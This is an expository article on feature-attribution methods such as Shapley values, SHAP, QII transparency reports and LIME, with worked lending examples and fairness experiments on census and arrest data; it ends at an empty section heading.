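# Turning feature-attribution scores into explanations people can read and use

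## Feature scores and what they leave unsaid

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by giving a number to each of the model's inputs, called features. For example, a bank might use a model to estimate the risk that a loan applicant will not repay, based on the applicant's age, income, savings and requested repayment period. If the estimate passes a threshold, the bank refuses the loan. Each feature's attribution score (some papers write "influence score") represents its influence on one such decision or on a set of decisions. Researchers developed these methods because the most accurate models are often too complex for even experts to read directly.

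Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, built a model of this sort using 1,000 German loan applications from the 1970s. One applicant wanted 48 months to repay, while approved applicants averaged around 18, and the model estimated a 70% likelihood of credit risk. The repayment period received the largest score against the applicant, followed by the checking account balance. Credit history counted in the applicant's favour. The method itself produces a column of signed numbers, and Van den Bulck and colleagues doubt that a loan applicant can make sense of an entry like +0.135. They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what the methods produce and what the people affected can use.

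### The Shapley value and SHAP

The most widely used scores come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group should divide money that its members had earned together, when each subset of members would have earned a different amount without the rest. In attribution, features take the place of members. The analyst first chooses a function *v* that gives every set of features a value, namely the effect of that set on the decision. The features then come in one at a time, in some order, and the analyst notes how much *v* changes when feature *i* arrives. The Shapley value of *i* is the average of that change over all possible orders:

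$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, and *S* runs over every set of features that does not contain *i*. The term in brackets is the effect of adding *i* to *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Datta, Sen and Zick defend this choice of average with a uniqueness theorem in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. Quantitative Input Influence (QII) is their family of measures of how the output changes when a feature's value is replaced at random. The theorem shows that only the Shapley value meets three conditions. First, two features that add the same amount to every set must receive the same score (symmetry). Second, the scores must sum to the total effect of all features together.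 Third, if a feature's added effect is at least as large in one situation as in another, whatever set it joins, its score must not be lower in the first situation.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is now the most widely used version. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined *v*(*S*) as the model's expected output given only the values of the features in *S*. This is the model's average output when no feature values are known and its output for this particular person when all of them are. SHAP scores divide the difference between these two outputs among the features. Computing the scores exactly takes a lot of computation because the number of sets doubles with each new feature, so Lundberg and Lee also supplied approximations. The name SHAP now covers a family of methods and the software that runs them.

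### Two lending rules, one pattern of scores

A small example shows what such scores leave out. A bank considers only two features, age (young or old) and income (low or high). The features are independent, and each value has probability one half. The bank refuses a young applicant with a low income. Let the value of a set of features be the probability that redrawing those features at random turns the refusal into an approval.

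Suppose first that the bank approves only people who are old *and* have a high income. Redrawing only age or only income changes nothing, because the other feature still rules out approval. Redrawing both gives an old person with a high income one time in four. The score for age is the average of what it adds in the two possible orders. Age adds 0 if it comes first and 1/4 − 0 = 1/4 if it comes after income, so its score is 1/8. By the same steps, income also gets 1/8.

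Now suppose that either old age *or* a high income is enough for approval. Redrawing one feature reverses the refusal half of the time, and redrawing both reverses it three times in four. Age adds 1/2 when it is redrawn first and 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 when it is redrawn second, so its score is the average, 3/8. Income again gets the same score.

| | Both conditions required (AND) | Either condition enough (OR) |
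|---|---|---|
| Chance of reversal, age redrawn | 0 | 1/2 |
| Chance of reversal, income redrawn | 0 | 1/2 |
| Chance of reversal, both redrawn | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Score for age | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Score for income | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| What would have to change | both features | one feature |

Under both rules, age and income each get half the influence, but one applicant has to change both and the other only one. *Understanding Tree SHAP for Simple Models*, in the SHAP software's documentation, uses the same pair of rules. Each feature scores −0.125 under one rule and −0.375 under the other. The scores are negative because SHAP measures how far a feature pulls the output down from the average, while the calculation above measures the chance of undoing the refusal.

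The sizes of the scores, 1/8 under the first rule and 3/8 under the second, reflect how often each rule approves applicants. The scores sum to the chance that a randomly drawn applicant would get the loan, which is 1/4 under the first rule and 3/4 under the second. A low total means that approvals are rare, but it doesn't identify the rule, because a strict bank could produce a low total with many different rules. A chart that shows each feature's percentage share hides even the difference in size.

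The difference in size also vanishes under another common way of scoring, which compares the applicant with one particular person who is old and has a high income instead of redrawing the features from the whole population. Under the AND rule, the first feature copied from that person to the applicant does nothing and the second secures the loan. Under the OR rule, the first secures the loan and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores 1/2 under both rules, so a reader can't recover the rule from the scores.

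Changing both features can even be a mistake. If a bank used an unrealistic rule and approved only applicants who meet exactly one of the two conditions, the young applicant with a low income would again see an even split, with 1/4 to each feature, but would be refused again after changing both.

The even split comes from the symmetry condition, not from a defect in the software. Age and income play interchangeable parts in all of these rules, so they must receive equal scores, and more computing power would only make those scores more precise. The rules differ in their interaction, meaning an effect of two features together that is not the sum of their separate effects. Under AND the joint effect exceeds that sum by 1/4, and under OR it falls short by 1/4. The Shapley value folds this difference into the individual scores, so readers can no longer see it. The German model uses 17 features,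 which form 131,072 possible sets, and the method condenses the values of those sets into 17 numbers. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more generally that Shapley values fit the ordinary sense of importance when a model adds up separate effects, but are of limited use when it does not. In one of its examples, each of *d* features receives the same share of the output, 1/*d*, whatever the feature's own value.

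### The open problem

In *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017, revised 2018), Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick derived a family of influence measures from a list of axioms. But they wrote in the conclusion that "Mapping numerical measures to actual human-interpretable explanations is an important open problem".

Sliwinski and colleagues cited two existing proposals. The first, suggested by Datta and colleagues in 2016, was to use linear explanations as transparency reports, which accompany a decision and state how much each feature influenced it. Linear explanations give each feature a single weight or score and treat the effects as adding up. The second proposal was to explain a model's behaviour through program code, in particular through subroutines found in the classifier's own source. Sliwinski and colleagues considered linear explanations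 easy to follow, but thought that they explain less than measures that take interactions into account. The two lending rules show how much interactions can matter. A line of code containing "and" or "or" would immediately show our applicant which rule applied, although a model with 17 features is unlikely to have a line that short.

### Where meaning can get lost

Four steps lead from the model to what the applicant does about the refusal: model to scores, scores to words, words to a reader's belief, and belief to action. It helps to treat these steps separately because fixing one does not fix the others.

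Some information is lost before anyone puts the scores into words. Besides interactions, the choice of comparison group matters, as SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* shows. In its simulated shipwreck, every woman and child survives and every adult man dies. The example explains the prediction for a young boy, who survives. When he is compared with everyone on board, his youth scores +0.385 and his not being female scores −0.145. When he is compared only with those who died, the scores are 1 and 0, and when he is compared only with the survivors, they are +0.14 and −0.14. The model and the boy stay the same, but the scores change because explaining how he differs from a typical passenger is a different question from explaining how he differs from the men who died.

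The uniqueness theorem guarantees less than it may seem to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem singles out one set of scores only after somebody has chosen the function *v*, and that this choice has its own consequences. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms and sorts them partly by how they remove a feature's information. One way is to condition on the remaining features, but according to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), the resulting scores are highly sensitive to sparse data and can be counterintuitive. An applicant who reads that income "contributed 0.2" therefore needs to know whom they are being compared with and which definition was used.

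Putting the scores into words brings different risks. A writer, human or machine, has to choose which features to mention. Van den Bulck and colleagues, for example, passed on only the three highest-ranked features of each case. The writer can also misreport the table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) includes a machine-written account of a prediction about a student. The account gives the wrong value for how often the student goes out, reports a negative influence as positive, and swaps the order of two features.

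Even text that reports the scores accurately can mislead. "Your age and your income counted equally against you" correctly reports the scores under both lending rules, but many readers will take it to mean that improving either one gets them halfway to a loan, which isn't true under either rule. Good prose may make the misunderstanding worse. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* that a language model that rephrases unreliable attribution results can make unsupported claims sound authoritative.

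How useful the scores are to the applicant depends on the purpose. Datta and colleagues hoped that transparency would help people find errors in their data and guide them in reversing a decision. A plain list of scores may be enough for finding errors: someone who sees income near the top, and knows that the bank has the wrong figure on file, can complain without knowing the rule. Reversing a decision is harder. A better-paid job would secure the loan under the OR rule, but under the AND rule it would make no difference for years, until the applicant is old enough. The scores, however well they are worded, do not show which rule applies.

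### Score fidelity and model faithfulness

Much of the literature uses "faithful" for two different things. The first, score fidelity, is how accurately a text reports the attribution scores its writer received. The second, model faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does.

He and Martens measure whether a narrative is faithful to its SHAP table. Their system extracts each feature's rank, direction of influence and value from the narrative, compares them with the table, and reports any mismatch. If it finds none, it certifies the narrative as "100% faithful to the SHAP table". He and Martens explicitly assume that the scores themselves are fully faithful to the model. Such checks are easy to run because they need only the text and the table, and they seem to work reasonably well. In *How good is my story?* (2024), a checker for rank and direction flagged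 8 of 60 narratives in a validation test, and on inspection 7 of the 8 contained mistakes or wording too ambiguous to settle.

The assumption matters a great deal, though, because a sentence can pass every one of these checks and still give the reader a false idea of the bank's rule, as the sentence about age and income does. Conversely, a clerk who writes "age mattered most, but you would have needed a higher income as well" misreports the scores under the AND rule but tells the applicant what they most need to know.

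Testing whether an explanation is faithful to a model requires checking it against the model. Kim and colleagues split a draft explanation into separate claims and test each one on the model. If the draft calls a feature decisive, for example, editing that feature should change the decision. They evaluated this method on systems trained to play Crafter, an open-world game, across 41 scenarios. A language model used each explanation to predict what the player would do in altered situations, and the researchers ran the player to check the predictions. Explanations that a language model wrote without the claim checks scored 0.99 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions based on them came true. With the checks, 46% came true and fluency was 0.97. These percentages depend on the test procedure and do not measure the share of true sentences in an explanation. The results still suggest that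 explanations should not be judged by how well they read. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, and adds that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions.

That holds for editing features as well. Under the AND rule, a tester might check the claim "your low income was a reason for the refusal" by changing income alone. The bank would still refuse, and a tester who stopped there would reject the claim. Changing age and income together would have shown that income mattered.

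## Transparency reports built from Quantitative Input Influence

Changing an input and watching the decision is also the basic step of QII, which Datta and colleagues designed in 2016 to supply the numbers for transparency reports. Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Transparency reports make AI decision-making accountable* (2016), lists the intended readers: people who want to know why a lender rejected them or why the police targeted them, organisations checking their own systems, and regulators looking for discrimination. (Online platforms also publish "transparency reports", but those are company-wide accounts of matters such as content removals and government data requests.)

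Computing the scores requires data on the people the system is used to evaluate and the ability to run the system on any input and see the output. It doesn't require reading the code. A bank has the data and access it needs for its own model, and a regulator might obtain them. A rejected applicant usually has neither the model nor the data, so depends on someone else to produce the report.

### Replacing one input at random

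Datta and colleagues explain the method with the example of a moving company that uses a machine-learning system to choose whom to hire. The system receives each applicant's age, gender, weight-lifting ability, marital status and education. Men in the applicant pool can lift more on average, and both gender and lifting ability correlate with getting hired. An analyst can't determine from those correlations which of the two the system uses. The distinction matters legally, because the company might be able to defend a preference for strong applicants as a business necessity.

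The analyst first picks a quantity of interest, meaning a number that describes the behaviour she wants to explain. Here it is the share of women the system approves, which is 20%. She then replaces the gender in every woman's record with a randomly drawn one, leaves the rest of the record alone, and runs the system again. The share stays the same. When she does this with lifting ability instead, the hiring of women goes up by 20%. She concludes that the system relies on lifting ability rather than gender. In symbols, the influence of input *i* is

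$$\iota(i)=Q(X)-Q(X_{-i}U_i)$$

where *Q* is the quantity of interest, *X* stands for the people as they are, and *X*₋ᵢ*U*ᵢ for the same people after input *i* has received a value drawn independently from the population. Gender scores zero. Lifting ability gets a negative score, because women's actual lifting ability lowers their approval rate compared with a random draw.

Because gender is drawn independently, it is no longer correlated with lifting ability or anything else in the altered records. If the approval rate changes, the system must be using gender itself.

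*Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015) proposed an earlier measure that used only records already in the data. It counted how often people who differed in exactly one feature also had different outcomes. Such pairs can be hard to find. When Sliwinski and colleagues considered the measure for their own dataset, every feature had zero influence because no two records differed in only one feature.

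Random replacement avoids that problem, but some of the altered records describe people who could not exist. Sliwinski and colleagues give the example of medical records, where a classifier might have to judge pregnant men. Its output for such a case still shows how the classifier behaves, but it is a strange basis for an explanation.

### From single inputs to sets

Replacing one input at a time often leaves the prediction unchanged. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then computed the influence of each input separately for 19,537 people. For more than half of them, every score was zero. These people were in the same position as the applicant under the AND rule, who has to change both age and income to get a different answer.

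Datta and colleagues therefore also replace several inputs together to measure their influence as a set. They draw the new values from the joint distribution of those inputs, so a redrawn age and a redrawn income still fit each other, though they may not fit the rest of the record. The marginal influence of one input is the influence of a set with that input minus the influence of the set without it.

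An input's marginal influence depends on which set of inputs it joins, but a report needs one number per input. Datta and colleagues average these influences with the Shapley value, which researchers had long used to measure power in voting. In a US presidential election, California has many more electoral votes than Pennsylvania, but Pennsylvania decides the result more often, which a count of electoral votes alone wouldn't show. Similarly, an input that can't change a decision by itself can still matter a great deal once other inputs have changed.

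### Four choices behind every report

Datta and colleagues call their general framework a "transparency schema". It has four parts, and whoever prepares a report has to decide on each one.

| Choice | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of interest | One person's result: which inputs mattered in my case? | The gap in approval rates between men and women: which inputs affect the gap? |
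| Intervention distribution | Values drawn from the population: what sets me apart from people in general? | The values of one particular person: why did she get the loan when I didn't? |
| Difference measure | Subtraction: how much does the chance of approval change? | A distance between probability distributions: how much does the whole range of possible outputs change? |
| Aggregation | Shapley value: how much does an input add, averaged over all orders? | Averages over small sets only: how much does it add when few inputs can change? |

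The choice of quantity can change what appears responsible. In the income classifier, marital status had the largest average influence on people's results, and gender and race had relatively little. Gender's low average influence doesn't mean that the classifier treats men and women much alike. When Datta and colleagues made the gap between men and women the quantity of interest, marital status again had the most influence, ahead of gender itself, so much of the gap came from an input that doesn't mention gender.

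A second classifier, trained on a survey of young Americans, predicted whether a person had a history of arrests. Drug history had the most influence on both its results and the gap between racial groups. Randomly replacing drug history widened the gap, which is surprising because drug history correlates with race, so removing the classifier's access to it might be expected to shrink the gap.

The difference measure matters mainly for systems that give a probability for each of several outputs, or that decide partly at random. Subtraction is enough for a plain yes-or-no decision.

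The scores depend on the aggregation rule. Suppose a bank approves only applicants who meet three independent conditions, each of which half the population meets, and an applicant meets none of them. If all three features are redrawn, the applicant is approved one time in eight. If fewer are redrawn, the applicant is never approved. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/24, so the scores sum to 1/8. The Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, gives equal weight to every set that a feature could join, so each feature gets 1/32 and the scores sum to 3/32. Datta and colleagues preferred the Shapley value partly because its scores add up to the whole effect. They also acknowledge that neither rule accounts for which changes are possible or desirable. An applicant who could realistically change only two inputs would have little use for an average over sets of ten.

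### What happens when gender is removed

To compare QII with measures of correlation, Datta and colleagues trained each classifier twice, once with gender as an input and once without it. They did this with four kinds of classifier on both datasets. The table gives the results for logistic regression, the simplest of the four:

| Measure of the link between gender and the result | Income, gender included | Income, gender removed | Arrests, gender included | Arrests, gender removed |
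|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.253 |
| Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Gap between men and women | 0.286 | 0.295 | 0.298 | 0.301 |
| QII of gender | 0.036 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |

Removing gender from the inputs barely changed the correlation or the mutual information (a more general measure of how much one variable reveals about another). With a support vector machine on the arrest data, the correlation even rose from 0.247 to 0.260. An auditor relying on these figures could not have told which classifier had access to gender.

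The zeros in the last row were guaranteed, since QII must be zero for an input that the classifier doesn't have. The experiment does show that the correlation measures can't do this job. The third row is at least as important. With logistic regression, removing gender barely changed the gap between men and women, because other inputs carried much of the same information. With the other classifiers the gap changed more, and in both directions. On the arrest data it fell from 0.335 to 0.228 for the decision tree but rose from 0.033 to 0.096 for the support vector machine. It never closed completely. A company could therefore truthfully report that gender had no influence while its system went on favouring men. Datta and colleagues make this point and recommend measuring influence on the gap as well.

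In a second experiment, Datta and colleagues tested whether QII could detect discrimination they had added themselves. They assigned ZIP codes to people at random and made some of the codes discriminatory, so that everyone in the protected group who "lived" there automatically got a negative result. As the share of discriminatory codes rose, the influence of gender on the income classifier's results rose almost linearly, and the influence of marital status fell. QII did detect the added discrimination, but this was a fairly easy test because the discrimination was crude and gender was available as an input.

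### Mr X, Mr Y and Mr Z

Datta and colleagues then produced personal reports for three people whose results were surprising. Each report is a bar chart of Shapley scores for the inputs. An input with a positive score made a positive result more likely, and an input with a negative score made it less likely.

Mr X is 23, left school in 11th grade, works in a craft or repair job and has never married. He comes from Vietnam, and the census data list him as somebody's child in the household. He had capital gains of $14,344. The classifier put him in the low-income group, although only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 belong there. Datta and colleagues suggest he might suspect his ethnicity or country of origin. According to his report, the inputs that counted most against him were marital status, relationship (his place in the household) and education.

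This gives Mr X some reason to drop his suspicion that the classifier used his ethnicity directly. He still can't rule out that his place in the household is partly a proxy for his background, or tell whether getting married would have changed the result. Marital status and relationship also overlap heavily for a young man who lives with his parents, so two of his three main reasons may be the same.

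Mr Y is 27, works in farming or fishing, and has only a preschool education. He reported capital gains of $41,310, and the classifier also put him in the low-income group. His occupation counted most against him. Datta and colleagues found it interesting that his low level of education was not very important to the classifier.

The chart gives reason to qualify that remark. The census data record schooling twice, once as a category ("Preschool") and once as a number (1). The bars appear to run from the most favourable input to the least favourable. If so, the category is near the favourable end, while the number is next to occupation at the unfavourable end. Mr Y could reasonably conclude that his job counted against him, but he would struggle to tell whether his schooling did.

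Because schooling is entered twice, randomly replacing one entry can also make a record contradict itself. When the analyst redraws only the category, the classifier may be given a man with a doctorate and a schooling level of 1. Redrawing both entries together would avoid this, since their new values would match, but someone first has to notice the overlap and decide that the report should have one line for schooling.

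Mr Z comes from the arrest data. He is a Black man born in 1984 who lives in the western United States. He has no history of drug use or smoking, which are both strong indicators of arrest, yet the classifier predicted that he had been arrested. His race, birth year and gender contributed most to the prediction.

Mr Z learns more from his report than the other two men do from theirs. If the classifier had ignored race, every marginal influence of race would have been zero, and so would the score for race. A score above zero therefore proves that the classifier used his race, which would give him strong grounds for a complaint against a police force that relied on the classifier. But he can't conclude that a classifier without race would have treated him differently, because the gender experiment suggests that other inputs may take over the influence of race.

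All three men are only records in a dataset, so nobody knows how they would have interpreted their charts. The classifiers were built for illustration and were never used to make decisions about anyone.

### Computing time and privacy

Computing exact Shapley values takes too long when there are many inputs, so Datta and colleagues estimated them from random samples. They calculated that with 37,000 samples, an estimate would have less than a 5% chance of being off by 0.01 or more. That is accurate enough to find the main inputs, but two inputs with nearly equal scores could swap ranks if somebody ran the report again.

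Generating a personal report took about 7 seconds for logistic regression, 8 for a decision tree and 9 for a decision forest, on an ordinary computer with 4 GB of memory. It took 2,522 seconds (42 minutes) for a support vector machine, because that classifier needs many distance calculations for each prediction. Reports on the gap between groups took less than a second for the first three classifiers and about four minutes for the support vector machine.

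Publishing influence scores could reveal something about the people whose data went into them. Datta and colleagues address this with differential privacy, a guarantee that the published numbers would have come out almost the same if any one person's record had been different. They add random noise in an amount that depends on how far a single record can shift the result. For a personal report, one other person's record among 32,561 can shift an estimated probability by at most 1/32,561, so very little noise is needed.

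Reports about the gap between a small group and everyone else need much more noise, because each member has a larger effect on the group's approval rate. Datta and colleagues considered a report no longer useful once the noise exceeded 0.005. The chance of this was practically zero for the 10,771 women in the data, about 0.006% for the 1,039 people listed as Asian or Pacific Islander, 8% for the 311 listed as American Indian or Eskimo, and 13% for the 271 listed under "other". Small minorities therefore get the least reliable evidence about whether a system treats them worse. An agency could add less noise, but that would weaken the privacy protection for members of those groups.

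The noise protects the other people in the dataset. It does nothing for an applicant whose own report falls into the wrong hands.

### In what sense the report is linear

Sliwinski and colleagues described these reports as linear explanations. The term can easily mislead, because QII doesn't fit a linear model to anything. The reports are linear in the sense that the scores add up. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the general form:

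$$g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i$$

In a QII report, *z*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* keeps the person's real value and 0 if it gets a random one. The starting value *φ*₀ is the average result in the population, and *φ*ᵢ is the score of feature *i*. When every *z*ᵢ is 1, the sum of *φ*₀ and all the feature scores equals the person's actual result.

For Mr X, the starting value is the share of people whom the classifier puts in the high-income group, and the scores have to bring this down to zero. The same is true for everyone else the classifier puts in the low-income group, so their scores always have the same total, however close any of them came to a different result. Their reports differ only in how they divide that total among the inputs.

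An ordinary linear model has a weight for each feature, such as a number of points per $1,000 of income, which a reader could use to work out what a raise would do. A QII score can't be used this way because it compares a person's actual income with random incomes. Adding the scores for marital status and relationship also doesn't generally give the effect of redrawing those two inputs together, so the analyst has to compute the influence of the pair.

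Some methods do fit a linear model to compute Shapley values. KernelSHAP, one of the approximations that Lundberg and Lee introduced, runs a weighted regression on the outputs of the model being explained for different combinations of switches. If it covers all combinations, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The regression is linear in the switches, not in age or income.

### Are such reports honest?

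In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) object to showing explanations of this general kind to the people affected. They want transparency to be honest, which they define as true, as comprehensive as necessary, and free of any intent to deceive. They think a good explanation has to be causal. But models learn from data in which many things vary together, and an analyst can infer a cause from a correlation only by accounting for every factor that might affect both variables, which is rarely possible.

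Mei and colleagues conclude that explanations based on non-causal relationships are "of dubious honesty to end-users". Experts may find them useful for debugging, but a company could also use them to persuade critics to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Their examples are feature maps and influence functions, which trace a prediction back to the training data. They don't include QII here, but earlier in the same section they group it with influence functions as methods that have moved away from a causal understanding of explanation.

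As a criticism of QII, this confuses what causes the model's output with what causes things to happen in the world. QII is a proper experiment on the model's output. The analyst controls every input and assigns the new values at random, so no hidden factor can account for a change in the output. It doesn't matter that the model learned from messy data, because the experiment tests the model as it now stands.

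A case from Sliwinski and colleagues shows why this control matters. The Chicago police used an algorithm to score people from 0 to 500 for their risk of involvement in a shooting. The algorithm used eight attributes, and race was not one of them. Sliwinski and colleagues applied their own measure, which works from the data alone, without querying the algorithm. For one person it gave race a score of 38.55, well above the 22.12 for his narcotics arrest. Race was correlated with the attributes the algorithm used. As Sliwinski and colleagues acknowledge, only access to the algorithm could establish that race wasn't an input. With that access, QII would have given race a score of exactly zero.

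Mei and colleagues are right on the second question. If Mr X got married, he would probably move out of his parents' home, and his hours or job might change too, but QII changes only the entry for marital status. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that confusing these two kinds of effect is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. An applicant who reads "marital status had the most influence" will naturally think of their life rather than a database entry, so an honest report would have to explain the difference.

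It is harder to ensure that a report is as comprehensive as necessary. A company that wants to look fair could publish the influence of gender on individual results, which was fairly low in the income classifier, and leave out what drives the gap between men and women. Every number in the report would still be correct. The schema's flexibility helps auditors, but it also lets companies hide unfavorable results, and QII has no built-in safeguard against this. A regulator could provide one by prescribing the four choices in advance.

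### What became of the proposal

In 2016, Datta and colleagues were looking for industrial partners to try QII on working systems. Lundberg and Lee published SHAP the following year, and it seems to have drawn most of the practical interest. In May 2026, an unofficial listing for the *shap* package showed 12.3 million downloads in 30 days. Downloads are only a rough sign of use, and they don't measure how many rejected applicants have received a report. QII still appears in teaching material, such as course slides by Stoyanovich that list it as a way to audit black-box models, alongside SHAP and LIME, which explains a decision with a simple model that approximates the original near that case.

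The newer tools also use parts of QII. KernelSHAP normally fills in missing features with values from reference data, even if they don't fit the rest of the record, which is very close to QII's random replacement. TreeSHAP, a faster version for models made of decision trees, lets the user choose between this approach and one that follows the patterns in the training data. The two give different scores when features are correlated. SHAP users therefore still face some of the choices in the 2016 schema, though those who accept the default settings may never notice them.

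*Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits QII with separating the question about influence from the method of computing the answer. The survey also proposes a ten-item checklist so that studies state the assumptions behind their scores.

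## Linear explanations and the interactions they omit

A QII report can't tell applicants how a raise would change their chances. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, produces something closer to an ordinary formula. It fits a simple linear model, known as a surrogate, to the original model's behaviour around one case and uses the surrogate's weights as the explanation.

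### Fitting a linear model around one case

LIME first rewrites the case as a list of statements that are true or false, such as "income of at least $65,000" for a loan applicant or "contains the word *bad*" for a film review. It then creates variations of the case by changing some of the statements at random, and runs the original model on every variation. Finally, it looks for a linear model that reproduces these outputs well, especially for the variations closest to the case, while using only a few of the statements. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, write the objective that LIME shares with several related methods as

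$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i)-w\cdot z_i\bigr)^2+\psi(w)$$

Here *x* is the case, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ are its variations, *f*(*z*) is the original model's output and *w* is the list of weights. *φ*ₓ(*z*) is larger for variations closer to *x*. The squared term is the surrogate's error, and *ψ*(*w*) penalizes complicated surrogates.

If a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, a statement's weight is how much the surrogate's output changes when that statement becomes true and the others stay the same. A weight of 0.2 for high income means that the original model's output tended to be about 0.2 higher in variations with a high income, other things being equal. For this applicant, a higher income might raise the output by more than that or have no effect.

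A reader could easily go wrong by taking weights that reproduce one decision perfectly and applying them to a slightly different case. In an invented example from Koriche and colleagues, a bank offers an applicant an interest rate of 8%. Two statements explain the rate, and a true statement counts as +1 and a false one as −1. "Debt at most 30% of income" has the weight −0.03 and is true. "Credit history of at least ten years" has the weight −0.11 and is false. The sum is −0.03 + 0.11 = 0.08, so the low debt takes three percentage points off the rate and the short credit history adds eleven. The applicant will naturally ask what happens once their credit history reaches ten years. With the same weights, the rate would be −0.03 − 0.11 = −0.14, which absurdly implies that the bank would pay the applicant 14% interest.

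### Why a published formula may not be enough

Suppose the bank's model really is linear and the bank publishes every weight. This would remove any doubt about the fit. But Stoyanovich and Goodman argued in 2016, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that people can know the whole formula behind a ranking and still not understand the result.

Stoyanovich and Goodman use a ranking of 51 computer science departments as their example. A formula might put three figures on a common scale and add them up, with weights of 0.2 for the number of faculty, 0.3 for a measure of publications, and 0.5 for the average score on the GRE, an admissions test. They conclude that size decides which departments end up at the top, although it has the smallest weight and a reader would conclude from the formula that the GRE matters most. The departments hardly differ on the GRE. Among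 those they list, the averages run from 772 to 800, while the number of faculty runs from 14 to 122. Large departments also publish more, so the formula in effect counts their size twice.

Their figures mostly support this. Dividing each figure by the largest one listed puts Carnegie Mellon, in first place, about 0.43 points ahead of Virginia Tech, in 48th. Publications account for 0.28 of the gap, size for 0.15 and the GRE for less than 0.01. Size is therefore the deciding factor only if it also gets credit for some of the publications. These contributions also depend on the scale. If the scale ran from the lowest GRE average to the highest, the same weight of 0.5 would make the GRE very important.

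To judge a feature's effect, a reader needs to know its weight and how far their own value is from the usual one. Stoyanovich and Goodman propose a "nutritional label" for rankings that lists the attributes with the most actual impact, compares the top ten with everyone else, and shows where scores are nearly tied.

Correlated features make weights harder to read still. Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models*, predict a child's age from standardised height and body weight:

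$$\text{age}=2.12\times\text{height}-0.94\times\text{body weight}$$

In a linear formula that predicts a child's age from height and weight, the coefficient for weight is negative, even though older children are heavier. Among children of the same height, the heavier ones tend to be younger. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest presenting such a formula in steps that change one coefficient at a time, and they report the prediction error after each step.

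| Order of presentation | Error at the start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height, then body weight | 2.04 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Body weight, then height | 2.04 | 4.74 | 0.25 |
| Largest improvement available at each step | 2.04 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Starting with body weight is worse than having no formula, because at that point the listener believes that heavier children are younger. Choosing the largest improvement each time gives a useful formula straight away, but after two steps it is still less accurate than the full one. To compare sequences, Bertsimas and colleagues multiply the error after each step *k* by *γ*ᵏ and add up the results. A large *γ* favours short explanations, and a small *γ* favours those accurate early on.

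This is sensible advice for explaining a linear formula, but it doesn't help with interactions, since the formula is linear at every step.

### Influence from records alone

LIME has to run the original model on all those variations. The monotone influence measures of Sliwinski and colleagues need only a set of records and their outcomes. The measures follow from six axioms:

1. Adding the same amount to a feature in every record leaves the scores unchanged.
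2. Rotating or reflecting the whole dataset rotates or reflects the scores in the same way.
3. Small changes in the records produce only small changes in the scores.
4. Swapping the two outcomes everywhere, so that every approval becomes a refusal and vice versa, leaves the scores unchanged.
5. Adding a person with a higher value of a feature and the same outcome can't lower that feature's score. Adding one with a higher value and the opposite outcome can't raise it.
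6. If a coin toss decides everyone else's outcome, the expected score of every feature is zero.

The fifth axiom gives the measures their name. If a bank claims it refused someone because of their age, finding older people it also refused should strengthen the claim, and finding older people it approved should weaken it. The axiom only makes sense for features with a natural order, such as age or income.

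Sliwinski and colleagues prove that every measure that satisfies all six axioms has the form

$$\phi(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}(y-x)\,\alpha\bigl(\lVert y-x\rVert\bigr)\,\mathbb{1}\bigl(c(x)=c(y)\bigr)$$

where *x* is the person in question, *y* runs over everyone else, and *c* is the outcome. The last factor is +1 if the two outcomes agree and −1 if they don't. The function *α* sets how much a person at a given distance counts, and the axioms require only that it is never negative.

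Suppose a bank refused a 60-year-old with an income of $30,000, and let *α* be one divided by the squared distance. The bank also refused a 65-year-old with the same income, which adds 5/25 = 0.2 to the age score. It approved a 55-year-old with the same income, which adds another 0.2, and a 60-year-old with an income of $40,000, which adds −10/100 = −0.1 to the income score. The totals are 0.4 for age and −0.1 for income, so refusals in these records go with higher age and lower income. The calculation measures income in thousands of dollars. In dollars, the income score would be −0.0001, and the axioms don't determine which unit to use.

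The measures are closely related to LIME. Sliwinski and colleagues treat a list of scores as a linear classifier and restate LIME's goal as minimising that classifier's squared error, with nearby points counting for more. Their own measures instead maximise cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two directions. The best scores point from the applicant towards people with the same outcome and away from people with the opposite one, but they don't predict any output. The overall size of the scores reflects how clear the pattern is, so random outcomes give small scores for every feature.

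### Race in the Chicago risk scores

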